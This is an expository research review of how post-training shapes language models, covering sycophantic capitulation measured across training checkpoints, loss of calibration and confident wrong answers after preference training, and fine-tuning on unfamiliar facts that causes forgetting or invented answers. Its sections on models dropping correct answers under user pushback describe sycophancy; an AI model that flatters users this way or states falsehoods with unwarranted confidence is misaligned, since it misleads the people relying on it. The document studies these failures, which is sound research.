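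This form of capitulation was already present after instruction tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave up its answers most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In Olmo 2, the rate rose after DPO and was higher still at release. SycEval scores show the same contrast, falling at DPO in Tülu 3 and rising in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues found a much sharper rise in Olmo 3, where the rate of giving in to objections more than doubled at DPO. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on the recipe, which fits the theoretical result that it can raise or lower agreement.

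Models gave up correct answers far more often when a reply named a wrong answer than when it only objected. Post-trained models followed the sentence "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their own answer. Olmo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at each post-training stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model, so post-training does not inevitably cause this weakness.

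### Planted answers at 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai also measured sycophancy during pre-training. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development, 504 of them from before the base model was complete. Early and later checkpoints may give different first answers, which makes it hard to compare how readily each changes its answer, so Huang and Cai wrote the first answer themselves.

In one of the 240 moral accounts, the narrator bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and deliberately replaces the chocolate chips with peanuts. The assistant's planted verdict is "wrong" in one version of the conversation and "acceptable" in another. The user then states the opposite opinion, makes a bare challenge or adds a neutral remark, and asks for the verdict again. The capitulation score is the rate at which the assistant changes its verdict after the opposing opinion minus the rate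 after the neutral remark, averaged over both planted verdicts.

In most of the 30 lines, the model already capitulated before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data enters the mix. About 0.21 of this rise came from the model changing its answer more often after an opposing opinion, and about 0.14 came from it changing its answer less often after a neutral remark.

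Deference in a single prompt, where the model has not already given an answer, stayed at 0.33–0.34 over the same steps. It was therefore present before training on instruction data began, which matches what Yao and colleagues found in other base models.

Instruction data is a plausible cause of the jump, but it does not always have this effect. The pre-training data for Apertus v1 8B, an open model from Switzerland, includes instruction-style text, but the base model's capitulation score was only 0.10, rising to 0.27 after instruction tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available checkpoint. Across 29 model lines, post-training changed the score by a median of 0.11, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

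### Whether base models capitulate

Yao and colleagues describe capitulation as a product of post-training, while Huang and Cai find it in most base models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the user says. Base models kept their answers when the user only objected, whereas the jump in Olmo 3 appeared when the user stated the opposite verdict as an opinion.

The results are closer when the messages are alike. At step 2,000 of mid-training, bare challenges affected Olmo 3 no more than a neutral remark did (−0.03), and at step 4,000 they had a modest additional effect (0.17). The question "Are you sure?" on its own added almost nothing. Conversely, in the study by Yao and colleagues, when the user named a wrong answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time, however firm its own answer had been. The Mistral base model still kept its firmest answers.

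The studies also differ in which answers they challenge. Yao and colleagues count only correct answers that the model itself produced. Huang and Cai plant a verdict that the model may never have chosen, so dropping it may be a correction. They could check this with a second set of 240 factual claims. Olmo 3 Instruct's deference was 0.42 when the planted verdict was correct and 0.38 when it was incorrect, so corrections do not account for most of the effect in that model.

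Prompt format and choice of model matter too. Yao and colleagues put base models into the chat template of their released versions, which a base model may never have encountered. Huang and Cai mainly used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, but tried templates as well. Their capitulation scores on factual claims include one base model that both studies tested, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Released model | Base, plain labels | Released, plain labels | Base, template | Released, template |
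|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The studies largely agree on Llama 3.1 8B: the base model gives in to pushback little, and the models post-trained from it give in more. Olmo 3's base model gives in a good deal in either format, but Yao and colleagues did not test it. They did test Olmo 2, but its base model stopped answering with a letter, so the conversational comparison excludes it. Their conclusion about base models therefore rests on three models and does not extend to every base model or every kind of pushback.

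Base models' high SycEval scores do not contradict it either. Every SycEval rebuttal includes a wrong answer, and half of the rebuttals come before the question, so those measure deference. The test also had no neutral remark for comparison. In another 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues report that base models "barely cave", but they used cues inserted into the prompt rather than objections to an earlier answer.

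The early conflict over opinions is harder to resolve. Perez and colleagues found plenty of agreement with stated opinions, while nostalgebraist found almost none. Yao and colleagues' distinction between deference and capitulation cannot explain the difference, because both tested deference. The models came from different developers, and the variation among the 30 open model lines suggests that differences in training data could be responsible, but nobody outside those companies can check this.

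### Which questions a model yields on

Two models with the same average sycophancy may be sycophantic on different questions. Huang and Cai found large differences of this kind between models trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut story, the probability that Nous Research's Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 after an opposing opinion. For Meta's Instruct model, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

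To find out when these patterns form, the researchers measured the effect of pressure on each of the 240 accounts at every checkpoint. They tested how well the pattern at an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model. Some questions are unstable even without pressure, so they used the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers as a baseline prediction and counted only the improvement over it. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing to that baseline.

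For six released Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, the base models scored at most 0.15, and the models' own checkpoints after preference training scored between 0.85 and 0.98. Models trained from the same bases by another route scored at most 0.44.

The conclusion that preference training plays a small part needs qualifying. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the score was 0.46 after instruction tuning and 0.92 after preference training, so preference training greatly changed which questions the model yielded on. Average sycophancy might not show this change. But in the sibling model Olmo 3 Think, instruction tuning had already brought the score to 0.92, and preference training added only 0.01.

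These patterns can appear without the usual sequence of training stages. Five experimental versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these versions, the base model's score on a broader set of user messages ranged from 0.33 to 0.94, so some largely kept their original pattern.

A developer could use the result to choose questions for a safety test. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of accounts on which pressure most increased how often Tülu 3 70B changed its verdict. A list made the same way from the model's own preference-trained checkpoint included 90% of those accounts, compared with 50% for a list from a related model with the same base and 20% by chance. Testing the related model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model itself.

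### Limits of the stage comparisons

Most of this evidence comes from models with three to eight billion parameters. Huang and Cai include some with 70 billion. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models of up to 72 billion, and again found that suggestions swayed the models' answers and that the models became firmer after post-training. None of the three studies follows a leading commercial assistant through its training, because the companies do not release the checkpoints.

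Base models are also hard to test as assistants. In the social test, only 15–48% of their replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on forum posters whom the community had blamed, the SmolLM3 base model sided with 0.2% of them and the Olmo 3 base model with 99.7%. Each model gave nearly the same label whatever the post contained, so the difference does not reflect opposite moral views.

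Yang and colleagues used OpenAI models to grade the replies, and a grader's errors could differ between a rambling base model and a polished assistant. The other two studies avoid a grader by reading the probabilities of particular answer letters or words, but this measures a forced choice, which may not match what a model would write at length. For Olmo 3 Think, the effects of pressure on factual claims, measured in these two ways, had a correlation of only 0.52.

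Data, training objective and duration all change from one stage to the next, so comparing two checkpoints does not show which of these caused a change in sycophancy. SmolLM3's developers made its final checkpoint by merging the preference-trained model with another checkpoint, which is not training in the ordinary sense. The published error ranges reflect variation between questions or sampled answers, not between training runs. Repeating the same recipe from a different random start might change how much sycophancy rises at each stage, and none of the three studies measured this variation.

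## Confidence in wrong answers before and after post-training

Even a calibrated base model must make some false statements, but it gives doubtful answers low probabilities, so software can flag or withhold those answers. Since 2022, most studies comparing models before and after post-training have found that post-training makes these probabilities less reliable for detecting wrong answers.

### The first measurements

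*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further, but the results depended heavily on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

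Versions of these models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5, which means raising each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling the results to sum to one. On a question with two options, a confidence of 95% becomes about 76%. The options keep their order, so the model's top answer doesn't change. A single temperature could not have worked so well if RLHF had scrambled the ranking of answers by confidence. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this method can't repair.

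OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match much worse. Yet average accuracy on exam questions barely changed, at 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF, and post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

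### Later confirmations and exceptions

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their released versions on MMLU. They tested each released model with and without its chat template to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the changed parameters.

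| Average of six models | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Released, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Released, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the increase in error after post-training came from the changes to the parameters. The increase also varied widely between models. The base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B had similar errors of about 0.06, but after post-training, the error with the template was 0.109 for Llama and 0.421 for Gemma.

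The effect also appears when models write their own answers. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and had another language model mark the replies. Released Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 models were all worse calibrated than their base versions, and in Olmo 2's checkpoints, several kinds of post-training harmed calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably so.

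Nakkiran and colleagues, much like Kalai and colleagues, explain that base models are well calibrated because pre-training should already have made any easy change that would lower the loss. But a model can correct its confidence in the meaning of an answer only if it can predict its likely answer before it starts writing. That is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and base models were indeed less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step.

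Instruction tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so in principle it could preserve calibration on questions like those in its data. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have different objectives, which don't guarantee that calibration is preserved. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which preference training concentrates probability on favoured answers.

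*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this distinction with an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. It trained copies of the model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. The supervised version had an average calibration error of only 0.034. The training data included exercises in judging answers, so ordinary instruction tuning may not work as well. The result still shows that some post-training can repair calibration, which fits the argument in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that calibration deteriorates because developers rarely measure it.

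### Wrong answers at 95% confidence

An average error says little about the most dangerous cases, in which a model is wrong and almost certain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 22,267 factual questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and TriviaQA. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 15.7:

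| | Right, 95% or more | Wrong, 95% or more | Right, under 95% | Wrong, under 95% | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,406 | 38 | 10,910 | 9,909 | 55.3% | 0.018 |
| Instruct | 4,996 | 596 | 5,157 | 11,494 | 45.6% | 0.262 |

Part of the increase comes from the Instruct model giving almost four times as many high-confidence answers, right or wrong. Of the answers given with at least 95% confidence, 2.6% were wrong before post-training and 10.7% after it. Across the five pairs, this share was 3–4% for the base models and 10–26% for the tuned ones. The warning therefore became less reliable, but by a smaller factor than the headline ratio.

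Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 8B through its training stages:

| Checkpoint | Right, 95% or more | Wrong, 95% or more | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR (released) | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors. Instruction tuning roughly quadrupled them, and DPO added the most. DPO also made the same model family less likely to give up correct answers under pressure. The two results are compatible, since a model is less likely to change an answer it gives a higher probability, whether that answer is right or wrong.

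The confidence measure depends on the length of the answer because it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer reaches 95% if its first token has a probability of 86% and the rest are certain, while a five-token answer needs only 78% for the first token. Full sentences can lower the score, because they contain ordinary words that the model could easily have replaced. In the Zephyr family, based on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, when answers grew to about ten tokens, then rose to 655 after DPO. With the threshold at 80%, the instruction-tuned checkpoint made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

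### Conflicting counts and the chat template

*The Alignment Paradox* gives different counts for the same models in different places. The Llama 3.1 comparison above uses the main results, in which accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in all five pairs, but accuracy rises in the appendix. On the appendix's two question sets combined, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from about 39% to 51% after post-training, and its confident errors rose from 23 to 672. The Tülu 3 comparison uses the same base model but lists 63 confident errors for it. Confident errors increase greatly in every version, but the study can't establish whether post-training made these models less accurate.

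The prompts could affect accuracy as well. The base models' prompts included two worked examples, while the chat prompts had only an instruction to answer with just the name. A program marked the answers by searching them for accepted names. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so faulty marking does not explain the rise in confident errors. They did not check answers below 95% confidence, which include most of the errors, so faulty marking could still affect the accuracy figures.

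To separate the chat template from the parameters, Huang and colleagues also gave the tuned models a bare question without the template. The counts for this test match the appendix:

| Confident errors | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the parameters account for most of the increase, but the counts support a weaker claim. Even without the template, tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models, but removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. The comparison is also imperfect because the bare prompt did not ask for a short answer. If the tuned models replied in sentences, that alone may have lowered their confidence scores.

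### What the user reads

Chat assistant users don't see token probabilities. Mistral 7B Instruct named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99.2% confidence, but the answer would have looked the same at 40%. A model can also become more confident in its wrong answers without giving more of them. For example, it might get the same 50 questions wrong before and after training, while its confidence in those answers rises from 40% to 96%. The higher confidence harms users if a product relies on the probabilities to filter answers, or if the model's wording also becomes more assured.

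Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state, as a percentage, how likely each of the four options was to be correct. The average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the released ones, compared with 0.75 for a model that says 100% for every option. The released models also gave percentages 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared as the assistant's own than when the user supplied the same answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* likewise found that models stated higher confidence after RLHF than before.

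Stated confidence can nevertheless be better calibrated than token probabilities, as Tian and colleagues found for instruction-tuned models in earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The two can also conflict. When Huang and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to answer "I do not know" if it was not completely confident, the instruction removed 75% of a sample of its confident errors, but also 35% of the correct answers it had given with similar confidence. The same instruction removed only 8% of Mistral 7B's confident errors.

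### Limiting the margin

*The Alignment Paradox* attributes part of the problem to DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers widens. Training on a pair therefore never reaches a natural stopping point, although its effect weakens as the gap grows. The proposed fix stops training on a pair once the gap reaches a maximum of

M_max = M₀ × e^(−γH/ln|V|).

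Here H is the entropy of the starting model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. M₀ and γ are constants. The limit is lower for prompts where the starting model was uncertain.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B Instruct, which made 1,615 confident errors before the experiment. After one pass through 3,000 preference pairs, it made 1,630 with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the limit, or 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the limit, or 35.3% fewer. Accuracy after eight passes was 43.8% with ordinary DPO and 47.6% with the limit.

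The limit prevented most of the harm from repeated training on the same pairs, but left almost all the confident errors that the model already had. Even with the limit, the calibration error rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

### Lost doubt or new false beliefs

Post-training could produce a confident error by replacing a correct answer with a false one, or by raising the probability of a false answer that the base model would also have given. The MMLU and GPT-4 results suggest that the second is more common, since calibration worsened while accuracy rose or stayed level.

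Tan and colleagues provide further evidence that models' token probabilities gave useful warning of wrong answers before post-training. They measured confidence in the released models' answers by the probabilities that the corresponding base models assigned to them. On TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, which is harder for these models, about half of the error remained. The method can't rule out that post-training introduced new false beliefs, because a base model would also give a low probability to a falsehood that the released model learned later.

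Released models retain some internal signal of when their answers are likely to be wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in base models' activations that control stated confidence, and the same directions still worked in the instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models may therefore have this signal but reflect it poorly in what they write.

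Sampling more answers often fails to reveal a confident error. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B repeated the same false answer about 70% of the time. On PopQA, the first token of the correct answer was among the models' five most probable tokens in only 21–28% of confident errors, compared with 46–56% on TriviaQA. Many of the PopQA errors therefore seem to be confident guesses at facts the models didn't know.

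The strongest evidence is that post-training removes signs of doubt, but it doesn't show how many new errors post-training adds. Researchers could measure this by taking each confident error from a released model and asking its base version the same question in the same format. If the base model gives the same wrong answer with low confidence, post-training has removed a sign of doubt, whereas if it reliably gives the right answer, post-training has introduced an error.

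## Experiments that teach models unfamiliar facts

Some example answers used in instruction tuning contain facts that the base model never learned. Many researchers suspect that imitating such answers teaches a model to state facts whether or not it knows them, which would help explain why confident errors become more common after instruction tuning. This idea is easier to test than most explanations of hallucination because researchers can choose which facts go into the training data.

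### Imitating someone who knows more

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the idea well known in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reports that he described a pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. Suppose the tuning data pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model has already stored this fact, it learns to output stored facts. Suppose another question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the model never stored that title, it learns to give a title it hasn't stored, even though the example answer is correct.

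Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already argued more generally that a model imitating people may lack information they acted on, so to reproduce their behaviour it has to guess that information and then act as confidently as they did.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two things that could happen when a model doesn't know the answer to a training question. It may memorise that one answer, which does little harm but teaches it nothing about other questions. Or it may learn to make up answers in general. Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning because they can't tell which facts a model has stored, and so can't keep unfamiliar ones out of the training examples.

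One reader of the essay objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it. That comparison can't show whether training on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination, because fine-tuning changes many things at once. Another reader objected that full fine-tuning updates all the parameters, so the model might store the new fact without becoming more prone to hallucinate.

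Experiments on Schulman's conjecture have used the word "hallucination" for two different failures. One is forgetting, where a model gives a wrong answer to a question it could answer before fine-tuning, such as placing Milan in Greece. The other is making up an answer, instead of abstaining, when the question is one the model could never answer, such as a stranger's birthday. The conjecture is about made-up answers, but the best-known experiment mostly measures forgetting.

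### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They first tested what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

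The researchers classed a fact as unknown if none of the model's 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. Another 24% were highly known, meaning that the most probable answer was correct with all ten sets of examples. The rest were either maybe known, meaning that the most probable answer was sometimes correct, or weakly known, meaning that only randomly sampled answers were ever correct.

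The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, trained the model on each for 50 passes, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point.

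With further training, the model also learned the unknown examples, and its accuracy on new questions fell. The drop was larger when unknown examples made up more of the training data. Training for just as long on only the known examples barely reduced accuracy, so the length of training alone did not cause the drop.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results with a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples).

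By this formula, learning the unknown half of an evenly mixed training set lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

They also trained on one category of fact at a time:

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at best stopping point | After 50 passes | Highly known test facts, best stopping point | After 50 passes |
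|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model failed on over 40% of the test questions it had answered most reliably before fine-tuning. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results, so a developer who kept only the facts the model knew best would lose some accuracy. Training on half-remembered facts seems to help a model recall others like them.

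The damage also extended to seven types of question that were absent from the training data, though the effects were less than half as large (+3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones). Training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general tendency to give answers not based on its knowledge.

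Gekhman and colleagues' main measurements can't confirm that. The models answered every test question, so they were wrong both before and after the damage on the questions they had never been able to answer. The falls in accuracy reflect forgetting. The researchers also did not separate facts that fine-tuning had erased from facts that the models still stored but no longer produced.

### Interference between similar names

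*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause of the forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts that the base model reliably got right. Accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% in the first two passes through the training data, then dropped about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

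A habit of guessing could explain this, as could a shortage of capacity, where new facts push out old ones, or interference, where learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training method were the same for both.

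The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by only 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. A shortage of capacity should have caused forgetting in both conditions. So should a general habit of guessing, because both training sets contained the same number of unfamiliar answers.

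They next made partly realistic names by replacing one or two pieces with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities.

| Names of 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
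| Two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The type of answer made little difference. In a further test with a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and about 4 points for identifiers, whether the countries given as answers were real, invented or random strings.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a vector k_x, and each answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of u_y k_xᵀ over all stored facts, and the score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀWk_x. The model gives the answer with the highest score. When a training step teaches it that subject j has answer a, the score of answer y for an older subject h changes by about

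η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. The last factor measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to that overlap.

Suppose Italy's score for Milan is 3 points above Greece's, and a batch of new Greek places shifts the balance toward Greece by 5 points times the overlap. An overlap of 0.7 shifts it by 3.5 points, enough for the model to place Milan in Greece, while an overlap of 0.1 shifts it by only 0.5. The model should therefore forget facts with a small lead first. In the experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maybe-known facts fell by about 21 points, compared with about 13 for highly known ones over the same training. Kaplan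 and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative, since it predicts which facts will suffer more but not by how much.

These results are strong evidence that a general habit of guessing is not the main cause of forgetting. They don't rule out such a habit, because the base model could answer every held-out question. For example, a model might learn to guess the country of any unfamiliar place and still answer correctly that Milan is in Italy.

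### Forgotten facts that are still stored

Part of the forgetting may be a failure of recall. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about some of these people through further pre-training, then fine-tuned it on questions for three passes. When all the facts of one type, such as every person's major, were new to the model in the fine-tuning data, its accuracy on that type of question about people it already knew fell by more than half. Its accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions also fell.

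The overall share of new facts mattered less than whether every fact of a given type was new. Accuracy fell slowly at first when new majors appeared alongside familiar ones, but a small number of new majors reduced it severely when the researchers removed the familiar ones.

Dang and colleagues then looked at the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. Training on new facts reduced the influence of the person's name on the answer, so the model relied more on the wording of the question. Adding a few familiar facts at the end of training restored attention to the name and much of the accuracy. The test facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have relearned them there and must still have stored many of the facts it had seemed to forget.

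This explanation is compatible with interference. Kaplan and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the names, while Dang and colleagues found that the damage spread most easily between questions with similar wording.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, developers may be able to prevent it without removing the unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried to do this with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on the full mixture, adding a penalty for differences between its predictions and the copy's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

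| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on parameter changes were much less effective, with accuracy on the held-out facts no higher than 83% even at their best settings. According to the theory, this is because a limit on the total change in the parameters restricts harmless changes as well as those that raise the score of a competing answer.

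Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. In larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, training all the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one component of the attention layers.

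### Inventing answers to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how a model responds to questions it can't answer. They reasoned that a model has difficulty learning the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can reduce its loss by learning what those answers look like as a group. They predicted that it would then give the same kind of answer, a "blind guess", to new unfamiliar questions.

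Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In both sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but in the second, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

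The researchers repeated the test with open trivia questions and three sets of labels. With correct answers throughout, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When they relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model instead abstained more often on unfamiliar questions. In the third set, they placed the same number of "I don't know" labels at random. That model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the useful behaviour came from attaching the label to the right examples. (They found the same fallback pattern with reinforcement learning.)

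Kang and colleagues also tested longer answers by fine-tuning the same base model on plot summaries. When they asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, the model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. It had learned the style of a plot summary but made up the details.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling. They changed the answers to the unknown half of an evenly mixed training set to "I don't know". Multiplying the share of questions answered by the accuracy on them gives these results at the best stopping point:

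| Per 100 test questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts with their real answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Unknown facts labelled "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Relabelling removed about 60% of the wrong answers and about one in six of the right ones. It also prevented the later fall in accuracy on the questions the model answered, and that accuracy was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

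Together, these experiments support Schulman's conjecture about inventing facts, but they do not show that instruction tuning creates the behaviour. Base models already invent facts, as the argument from once-seen facts predicts. The tuning examples determine whether the model continues to invent them or learns to abstain.

### Real instruction data

Instruction tuning uses long answers and many kinds of task, so trivia questions represent it poorly. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five passes over 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They tracked 229 facts on the dataset's subjects that the base model already knew. They also used another model to judge how often the tuned model's replies were better than reference answers.

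| | Known facts answered correctly at the end | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning first raised factual accuracy to 86.9% after three passes, then lowered it by 7.4 points. The final model answered only about six fewer of the 229 questions correctly than the base model, and stopping after three passes would have avoided that drop. The test didn't include a version of Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, so the results don't show whether those facts caused the decline.

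Alpaca was also a natural choice because of a prediction by Schulman. He had said that small models tuned in the Alpaca style, on answers from a larger model, would hallucinate more because they store fewer facts than the model they imitate. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts already stored in the base model, so their results don't settle his prediction, which is about made-up facts.

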